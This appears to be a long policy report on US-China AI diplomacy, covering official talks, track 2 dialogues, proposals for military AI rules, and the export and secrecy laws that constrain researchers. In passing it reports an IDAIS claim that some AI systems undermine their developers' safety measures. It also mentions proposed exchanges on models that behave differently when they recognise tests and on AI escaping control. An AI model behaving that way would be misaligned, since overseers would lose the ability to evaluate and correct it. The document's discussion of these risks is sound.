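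Neither man called the controls proof of hostile intent, but one could easily argue that they are. The United States withholds chips to keep Chinese AI weaker than its own. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit AI had the same purpose, especially after reading Americans who say their country must win the AI race.

The dispute over chips did not block the talks of 2026, which suggests that distrust alone is not enough to prevent cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion when he proposed the alerts to Chinese officials on 20 September. China agreed to a channel within a week. The dispute was still unresolved in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, yet Bessent secured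 an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Both steps, however, required little sacrifice or trust from either government.

Distrust should matter more when a commitment requires a larger sacrifice. A state that fears cheating can ask for inspections, but inspections can't reveal what a rival wants in the long run. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is planning to invade Taiwan. An American official who agreed with them would expect Chinese inspectors to look for weaknesses to exploit in that war, so distrust makes every leaked secret seem more damaging.

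### Who would run the talks?

Even two willing governments might struggle to organise serious talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the officials who know how to test advanced AI models are not the ones who decide policy.

Most of the expertise in Washington is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements and has no power to block their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's backing to manage the talks with China, but his staff is small and his department has rarely dealt with AI. China divides responsibility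 for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military. It has no body with clear authority to judge how dangerous an advanced model is.

If this explanation is right, we should see leaders make announcements that nobody can carry out, and the record fits that well. The talks that began in Geneva in 2024 didn't continue after the change of president, which the Asia Society attributes mainly to their reliance on generalist diplomats without technical expertise or authority over advanced models. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the new incident channel.

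Responsibility has also moved between departments. In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The first dialogue of September 2026 took place within economic and trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The armed forces were not in charge of either set of talks, so no department would have been clearly responsible for a proposal to compare how the two armies test drones.

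But the American bureaucracy manages much deeper cooperation with allies. Seven American bodies took part in the 2024 AUKUS trial, so a government can overcome divided responsibility when it wants the result. The Asia Society's analysis also concerns advanced commercial models, and responsibility for testing weapons is probably clearer, since armies have always tested their own. The analysis treats mistrust as fundamental, and claims only that weak institutions explain why political will, when it does appear, may produce so little.

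Secrecy causes some of the disorganisation. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, because published thresholds might reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. An American negotiator could not show those thresholds to the Chinese even if both governments wanted to compare their standards.

The Asia Society suggests that cooperation would be easier to start on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. The US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so the US has one group of officials with both technical skill and a security role. Progress on misuse would still not address the two countries' own military AI.

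### Is arms control the wrong approach?

At a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. Missile negotiators could count missiles, but there is no agreed measure of how capable or dangerous targeting software is. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

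Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker, hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He wanted technical exchanges that did not depend on binding limits. Engineers could discuss how to test for loss of control, what to do about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build an environment that a model can't escape. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* borrows his idea of "parallel" discussions and actions, a form of coordination in which each country can work on the same problem at home.

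Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. He wanted the dialogue to be official because it needed approval from China's top leaders. The speakers had modest hopes for the November talks. They hoped for a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about incidents that might cross borders.

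Many American specialists share Lewis's doubts. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to the most advanced AI. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that made military systems recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or because they would otherwise lose access to valuable markets.

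The record gives little sign that a framework other than arms control would bring much deeper cooperation. If the arms control framework were the real obstacle, we would expect governments to reject treaties but accept standards and exchanges. The United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Bessent looked forward to an exchange on testing models. But neither the United States nor China signed even the voluntary A Coruña document, and neither has since announced an exchange of test methods.

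The objection to arms control is also partly about secrecy, because Vaynman and Volpe base their doubts on what monitors would have to see. The data Lewis wants are probably scarce partly because armies hide their failures.

### What if inspections revealed nothing else?

If engineers perfected an inspection that revealed only whether a country was obeying a limit on military AI, some version of a deal would be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model. States in a trust dilemma would have the reassurance they needed.

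The United States might still refuse to cooperate if it were confident of a lasting lead, and so might China if it expected to catch up. The Chinese military might also stay away if Allen is right that it benefits more from China's calls for dialogue than it would from taking part. Relative gains and military reluctance could therefore replace secrecy as the main explanation. The evidence for relative gains is stronger on the American side, because Trump has linked his reluctance to the US lead. On the Chinese side, the military's refusals are stronger evidence, though we know of them from only one man's account.

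Distrust and divided bureaucracies are more likely to add to the secrecy problem than to be separate reasons for holding back. Distrust makes leaks seem more dangerous, and a government without people who can judge which disclosures are harmless will tend to refuse them all. Doubts about arms control also add to the problem, because they discourage governments from working on verification they don't expect to use.

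The United States and China have so far turned down commitments that require much less cooperation than inspections, so secrecy need not have been the deciding obstacle. It could become one if both governments wanted limits. Technical experts could then help by designing inspections that reveal less, but this would do little to persuade a government that expects to win the race.

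## What have unofficial US-China dialogues on AI achieved?

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI privately since 2019, including in years when their governments mostly would not do so. They have compared vocabulary, simulated crises and proposed measures for officials to consider. These talks may also have helped prepare the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, though the public record doesn't prove it. Computer scientists from the two countries have also signed several joint statements on AI, mostly about dangers other than war.

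### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented talks on military AI are between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They grew out of a conference session on AI that CISS held in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a regular dialogue, and the two teams first met that October. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name Fu and John Allen, a retired American general, as the founders. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the talks.

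Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained why it began at a public event in January 2025 (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States*, 2025). He said people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, and the two countries had hardly any way to explain their intentions to each other. He and his colleagues also believed that rules on nuclear proliferation had begun between the superpowers and then spread, and they hoped rules on military AI might do the same.

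The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They met online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries, with recent rounds in Bali, Venice, Dubai and Munich. Between 30 and 40 people usually attend. The American side has included Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and now leads the delegation, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. The Chinese side has included Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, and Li Qiang, a professor of military law.

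Most of these people work on policy, but a few have technical jobs or work closely with engineers. According to CISS (2025), Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing for the US Air Force, co-chaired a session on terminology at the February 2025 round. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security policy at the AI company Anthropic, chaired another on ranking risks.

Both governments know a good deal about the unofficial dialogue. Xiao and Zhu say that the think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. These links let participants pass ideas to officials, and neither government has to guess what its citizens are discussing with a rival.

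### Glossaries, memos and invented crises

Early on, the teams found that they were using the same words differently, so they set up a working group on terminology. The first six terms they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that agencies of their own governments had already published, rather than trying to write a shared definition of each term.

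The two sides describe the result differently. Xiao and Zhu report a "consensus on 25 terms", while Brookings calls the product "parallel glossaries". The teams probably agreed on which terms mattered and where their governments differed, rather than on what the terms mean. Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that the teams disagreed about how to separate autonomy from intelligence. That disagreement matters for any limit on weapons, because a simple mine can act without a human, while a very capable program might only give advice.

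Comparing definitions was still useful. Dong Ting, who joined the working group in 2023, said the group discussed "meaningful human control" to find out why the two countries understood the phrase differently. A diplomat who knows why is less likely to mistake a difference in translation for a refusal. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which took ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

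Before the early rounds, each team also wrote memos on how AI fails. Meserole thought these were among the most valuable things the dialogue produced. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand the weaknesses of military AI, they may assume that China will field unsafe systems quickly, and conclude that the United States has no time to wait for its own tests. The memos showed each team that the other understood the problem. Meserole said this helped them answer people who wanted to rush AI into service. His account shows how the talks could make weapons safer without an agreement between governments, but he doesn't identify a decision that the memos changed.

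The teams had few real accidents to study, so they invented scenarios involving autonomous weapons, AI in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI mistake from turning into a larger war. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed which dangers it took most seriously.

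These exercises let people discuss a war between their countries without accusing each other of planning one. Lu said that nearly all the players stressed the need to keep humans involved. But this would be harder to do in a real war, when waiting for a human to decide might mean losing a ship.

The talks have also moved beyond military AI, and the teams now spend much of their time on dangers that neither country's armed forces would cause on purpose. The first rounds concentrated on AI-enabled weapons, including target identification, training data and the laws of war. By October 2024, the agenda in Venice consisted of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, disinformation and plans for the project (CISS, 2024). The February 2026 round covered loss of control over AI, ways to rank its risks and misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). The teams still address military questions. They ran an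 exercise on AI in command systems in 2025 and discussed nuclear and biological security in 2026.

### From a crisis model to eight proposals

The dialogue's most developed work on military AI is a set of essays by four of its members. It opens with a model by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

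Suppose a naval drone's software mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker (the initiation). The drone fires (the action) and kills the crew (the effect). The boat's home country then sends its own drones to the area (the response). These drones also use AI, so they could make another mistake and start the cycle again.

A crisis can start with a technical failure or a government's actions. Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: an error that engineers can identify, an error they can't identify because the model is too opaque, and a signal distorted by something in nature. Governments can start a crisis by disrupting or destroying another country's systems, whether deliberately, by accident or through an unauthorised act.

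Two governments could not write rules for all of these at once, so Sisson compares ways of choosing where to begin. Risk is usually measured as the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, but nobody has enough data to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, though they would miss the ones they hadn't imagined. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment and revise the list as technology changed.

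The choice of ranking method affects what gets attention. Surveillance software is already in use and can go wrong in many ways, so it would probably come first in a ranking by maturity or by number of scenarios. A program that warned of nuclear attack might come first in a ranking by seriousness, because one false alarm could kill millions of people. Sisson sees no basis for calling any method the best. In his reply, Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers a hybrid that starts with mature systems and monitors newer ones.

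Kahl's reply turns the model into eight practical proposals. The table matches each with the closest level of cooperation on the ladder from shared statements to monitored limits.

| Kahl's proposal | Closest level |
|---|---|
| Sort failures and incidents into common categories | Shared statement |
| Define dangerous military uses of AI | Shared statement |
| Require a human to authorise any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime | Shared statement |
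| Promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command | Shared statement |
| Give notice of exercises that use AI, and report safety lessons afterwards | Hotline or similar measure |
| Set standard procedures for communicating about unintended effects | Hotline or similar measure |
| Protect official channels against AI forgeries | Hotline or similar measure |
| Exchange principles and documentation for testing, "not code" | Exchange of test methods |

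None of Kahl's eight measures needs joint testing or inspectors. He proposes nothing more intrusive because of the transparency-security trade-off, which he thinks is especially hard to escape when a drone that uses AI can look just like one that doesn't. Parts of his list are still much more precise than anything the governments have published. For example, a rule that a human must authorise any use of weapons during an air intercept would leave far less room for argument than a promise that humans will be "involved" in military decisions.

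These are Kahl's proposals, and his Chinese colleagues did not sign them. Sun's reply partly overlaps with them. He suggests advance notice of deployments and a detailed log of AI errors, and warns that the human who supposedly controls a weapon often does little more than give formal approval. Xiao argues that American export controls have deepened a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices.

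The Chinese participants were still cautious in 2026, after nearly seven years of meetings. In June, CISS published a collection called *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In it, Sun, a regular member of the dialogue, doesn't think the two governments are ready for technical work on military AI, and advises them to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation" (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao does recommend joint discussions on safety testing.

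### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to a typical meeting of technical experts. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The meetings are about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them with partners in the host countries.

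Many participants in these dialogues build or study AI systems. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; researchers from Anthropic, the Chinese AI company StepFun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and governance specialists.

The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already can, and tend to, undermine their developers' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety tests from developers, called for red lines that others could verify, and urged research on systems that are safe by design. In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and discussed attacks that use AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning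 that, within a year, non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now. They expected the danger of biological misuse to follow soon.

IDAIS members sign a joint statement at the end of each meeting, which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams rarely attempt. Their different subjects probably explain much of this. An American and a Chinese scientist can both condemn an AI that deceives its makers without criticising either country's armed forces. If they tried to write a joint statement on drones that select their own targets, they would soon have to discuss weapons that both countries are building.

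The two dialogues partly overlap, however. Fu Ying has signed several IDAIS statements, and the Berggruen Institute co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice. Shared members and funders may partly explain why both groups express some of the same concerns, such as the misuse of AI by terrorists.

### How organisers protect participants

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) draw on past scientific meetings, handbooks on track 2 diplomacy and their own experience to advise organisers. Their advice is intended for meetings like those of IDAIS, with mainly technical participants and a focus on catastrophic risk.

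One recommendation is to hold talks under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers might also publish only some of the participants' names, so that a cautious researcher can attend quietly while well-known scientists lend the meeting credibility. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams went further at first and published nothing about their talks for several years. Meserole thought this took pressure off the conversations, and that private dinners helped people trust each other.

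Confidentiality in these dialogues has limits. A former senior US official who took part in the separate track 2 series that met in Thailand told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because an intelligence report might get the group's ideas to Chinese leaders faster. An engineer who knows how an unreleased model works has more to lose than a former official with a message to deliver.

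Guest and colleagues therefore suggest prohibiting participants from sharing technical specifics, inviting only people likely to follow that rule, and setting an agenda of conceptual questions. But engineers are useful at these meetings because they know the details, so the more strictly organisers enforce the rule, the less an engineer can add to what a well-read policy analyst would say.

A neutral venue keeps either side from feeling that it is on the other's territory. Guest and colleagues mention Singapore and Switzerland as examples. IDAIS has been less strict about neutrality, meeting twice in China and twice in Britain, but it includes people from many countries. Their presence can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, and make participants less likely to be accused of dealing with an adversary. But of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, Guest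 and colleagues class all but the United States, China and India as clear American allies, so Chinese participants might see experts from other countries as mostly on the American side.

### Should these meetings discuss military AI?

Guest and colleagues also suggest that safety dialogues should avoid focusing on military uses of AI. People often see national security as zero-sum, so participants who came to discuss accidents might start to think about which country is ahead, and go home wanting their own country to build more powerful systems. The researchers say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen others become more interested in developing AI after hearing warnings about it.

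IDAIS has mostly kept to subjects of the kind they recommend, and one of the three, Fynn Heide, now heads the Safe AI Forum. The advice makes sense for a meeting meant to prevent accidents with civilian AI. But if every organiser followed it, scientists would meet their foreign colleagues only at talks that excluded military AI, and the talks on weapons would go on without them. Their absence from the weapons talks would then be weak evidence of whether they were willing to attend.

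The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue suggests that the danger is manageable, because its teams began by discussing weapons and kept meeting through very bad years in US-China relations. Schneider's scenarios directly addressed the problem that worried Guest and colleagues by giving both sides a shared accident to contain. However, the teams are mostly policy experts, who are used to talking about rivalry. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) predicted that unofficial talks would remain the most productive place to discuss AI and military security, because they deal with practice more than principles. It also recommended inviting more people from universities and industry.

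### Did the talks lead to the nuclear statement?

At the January 2025 event, Kahl said that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the points the two teams had agreed on, and that they were proud Biden and Xi had endorsed it in Lima. Brookings had reported the teams' agreement in April 2024, seven months before the presidents met. The idea could have reached the presidents through the official observers, the summary reports, or well-connected members such as Kahl and Fu.

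But no public document shows an official taking the idea from the dialogue. Stronger evidence would be a memo citing the talks, an account by someone who negotiated the statement, or distinctive wording that appeared first in the unofficial texts. American officials also didn't need to get the principle from the dialogue, since the first version of the US declaration on military AI already covered nuclear decisions in February 2023.

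The dialogue could still have helped in a smaller way. If Chinese experts with links to their government accepted the principle in private, American officials had some reason to think Beijing might accept it in public. This seems the most plausible form of influence, though it is hard to prove. Xiao and Zhu's article shows that in April 2024 they thought official talks specifically on military AI were unlikely in the near future. Even people at the centre of the dialogue therefore don't seem to have expected the Lima statement, which is slight evidence against a larger role.

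Official diplomacy has clearly influenced the unofficial dialogues at least once. At the November 2025 round in Dubai, the teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons "building on the consensus" that the US and Chinese presidents had reached, according to CISS (2025).

An anonymous participant in the Thailand series similarly told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi without track 2 talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand session and planned to meet them again afterwards, which is good evidence that the group had access to officials. The only evidence that the talks affected the summit is this participant's opinion of the group's own work.

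The official agreements of 2026 show little sign of the dialogue's more detailed work. The incident channel announced in September resembles Kahl's proposal for standard communication procedures, but the governments published no categories of incident for it. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding did not define human involvement, which the two teams had spent years discussing. Officials may be using the dialogue's glossaries in private, but so far they have publicly adopted its simplest ideas without the definitions.

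The influence of IDAIS is just as hard to trace. Its scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in 2024 and 2025, and IDAIS says the officials at the first meeting "expressed enthusiasm". In 2026 Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, his first known mention of the risk. But DigiChina's *Forum* warns that his remark doesn't clearly show that Chinese leaders share the scientists' worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

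### The case against track 2

The most obvious objection to these dialogues is that participants can't commit their governments to anything. Xiao herself told the January 2025 audience that tension between the two countries had made the dialogue's progress difficult and somewhat limited, and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder.

Another difficulty is knowing whether participants are giving their own views. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, which may limit what they can say. An American might mistake an approved position for a private opinion, or disbelieve a genuine one. But the same ties make Chinese participants better messengers, so Track 2 talks with experts who had no connection to Beijing would probably be less useful, even though they would be more candid.

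Unofficial talks might also replace official ones. A government whose military refuses to discuss AI risks, as China's twice did, can point to the unofficial talks as proof of goodwill. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, but the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. None of this shows that the Chinese military would have agreed to talks if the unofficial ones had stopped.

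Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman of the Brookings team answered such doubts on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. Edelman, who has worked in government, agreed that track 2 participants are not the government, but said that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue. He also said that talks don't need trust, and that the dialogue has lasted because both countries fear that AI could draw them into a war neither wants. Xiao thinks that trust has to come first, but the dialogue has survived years of low trust, which favours Edelman's view.

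Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance. That may well be true of diplomacy, but a failing dialogue would also have many meetings that achieve nothing, so it is hard to judge whether the dialogue is working. Edelman's point about time is easier to check. If officials rely on private experts for detailed work, the definitions, error logs and test principles those experts have proposed should begin to appear in the official dialogue.

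## How do national security rules reach the individual researcher?

A policy expert at a US-China dialogue can usually discuss doctrine or treaties without asking a lawyer, but an engineer has more to check. If she explains how her team tests a drone's vision software, her explanation may count as an export under American law, even if she gives nobody a document. Chinese engineers face their own secrecy and export laws. These rules mostly restrict what people may share and with whom. Although few of them forbid anyone to attend a meeting, the rules give employers strong reasons to refuse permission.

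### When a conversation is an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most controls on dual-use technology. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who wants to share such technology with a foreign colleague, or her employer, may therefore need a licence first. American citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

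Under export control rules, a conversation can count as a release of technology. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways to release technology, alongside sending non-public data. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of infrared camera technology, which many drones use to see at night. Transferring it to a Chinese national in the United States may count as transferring it to China.

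It isn't always obvious which of a person's countries counts. BIS's general explanation refers to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but its guidance on biological research uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian might want to ask a lawyer which test applies to her.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the main exemption from the dual-use export rules covers technology or software that results from fundamental research and that researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists normally publish and share widely. Research that uses only public information needs no licence either, so an American and a Chinese engineer can discuss a published paper on object recognition wherever they meet.

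The exemption covers the results of research but not all the information used to produce them. If a company lends a university the controlled design of an infrared sensor, the team can publish what it discovers, but may need a licence to show the design to a Chinese student. The exemption also doesn't cover results that a company keeps to itself. These include much of the useful knowledge about testing, since few companies publish the images that their products failed on.

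Technology designed for weapons comes under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The department's policy is to refuse licences for China. The rules also cover helping a foreigner to design or test a weapon, so discussing with a foreign colleague how to test an armed drone could be illegal even if nobody hands over a file.

Some restrictions depend on whom a researcher is dealing with. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations, including Beihang University in Beijing, that need special licences to receive American technology. The Treasury keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations with which Americans may do almost no business, and another of Chinese companies in which they may not invest. A Chinese engineer's employer may be on one list and not the others, and the consequences vary greatly depending on which list it is.

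### Grants, visas and the science agreement

An engineer can comply with every export rule and still put her university's funding at risk. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list names foreign organisations, many of them Chinese, Russian or Iranian, that it thinks might exploit American research. According to *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon is barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with anyone on the list. The ban therefore covers open research that export law exempts. Researchers must also disclose affiliations with listed organisations, including any part in foreign talent recruitment programmes.

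In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities, including MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, to audit their links with these organisations immediately. By October the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary steps against organisations that weren't on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". It did not announce funding cuts for any of the 30, but its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, warned that universities with poor research security could lose funding. An administrator might easily conclude that ending a lawful relationship is safer than defending it.

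Congress renews the funding ban through its annual defence bills. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* lists the extension for 2026. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would extend the ban again and write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law, but Congress has not yet passed it.

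A much broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, was not included in the 2026 act. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the proposal would have barred federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign organisations. In February 2026, AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) urged lawmakers to avoid duplicating what universities and agencies already do.

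The science agreement between the United States and China gives AI researchers little official support for working together. The two countries first signed it in 1979 and extended it for five years in December 2024, but the extension covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The agreement applies to work between government agencies, so it doesn't stop a private American laboratory from cooperating with a Chinese one. But an American engineer can't cite it as a sign that her government wants her to discuss AI with Chinese colleagues.

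A proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020, which has no expiry date, bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. It applies to people with links to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. When American employers petition for certain work visas, they must certify whether they need a licence to share controlled technology with the new employee. Organisers can avoid the entry rules by holding meetings in a third country, as Brookings and Tsinghua do, but export rules still apply to American technology abroad.

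### How NeurIPS excluded too many people

In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California, so it has to obey US sanctions law. But The Transmitter reported that the policy linked to a broader set of restrictions than the law required NeurIPS to follow. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies the policy would exclude. Both are on the Treasury's list of companies in which Americans may not invest, but that list does not prohibit reviewing their papers.

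Senior Chinese researchers resigned from roles at NeurIPS, and the China Computer Federation urged people to disengage unless the conference changed the rule, according to Caixin Global (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science professionals, announced a boycott. The association complained that the policy brought "political hegemony" into academic exchanges, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

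NeurIPS corrected the text and apologised, blaming a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. No official had ordered the wider ban. NeurIPS said it welcomed papers from all "compliant institutions and individuals", so organisations under full sanctions remain excluded. After the Chinese associations called for a boycott, a researcher at an unsanctioned Chinese university could still lawfully submit a paper but had to consider how others in China would view it.

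### Chinese secrecy and travel rules

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. People whose jobs give them access to secrets need official approval to leave the country, and restrictions can continue for a time after they change jobs. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must protect data the state considers important and may need a government security assessment before sending the data abroad. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data and applies when a Chinese citizen provides controlled items to a foreigner. A Chinese engineer could therefore break Chinese law by describing a controlled system to an American in Singapore.

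Engineers with no access to secrets may still need their employer's permission to travel abroad. Chinese state universities and state-owned companies commonly require it, and some keep their staff's passports. Practice varies, and no published national rule appears to require approval for every AI researcher.

The best-known restriction on AI leaders is reported advice rather than law. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai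 but no official ban.

That report relies on unnamed sources and covers only the United States. It doesn't show that Singapore is off limits, although an official who feared leaks in San Francisco would presumably fear them in Singapore too.

A more serious restriction remains unconfirmed. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, mentions reports that Beijing had stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving China, complicating Meta's plans to buy the company. Even if the reports are true, they concern a few people in a business deal, so they are weak evidence of how China would treat a scientist going to a safety meeting.

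### Two American interventions in 2026

The rules can change with little notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from its other users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

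Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic said the government had described only a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

The order broadened what counts as an export by treating remote access to a model as a release. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS had long held that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology or source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that the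 head of BIS later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). For up to 18 days, a foreign engineer's right to use her own company's models had depended on her nationality rather than her conduct. The order did not cover meetings. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) told AI companies and their customers to assess whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, and a company that has just done so may be more nervous about sending staff to meet Chinese engineers.

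In the other case, the companies themselves announced the restrictions. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

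The decision not to publish may also take the work outside the export exemption, which covers only research that people intend to publish. A cryptographer at either company might then need a licence to explain her work to a foreign colleague down the corridor, even if that work would normally have gone to a conference.

Further restrictions have been reported or proposed, but are not official. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The agency was reportedly also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified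 and be forbidden to read it.

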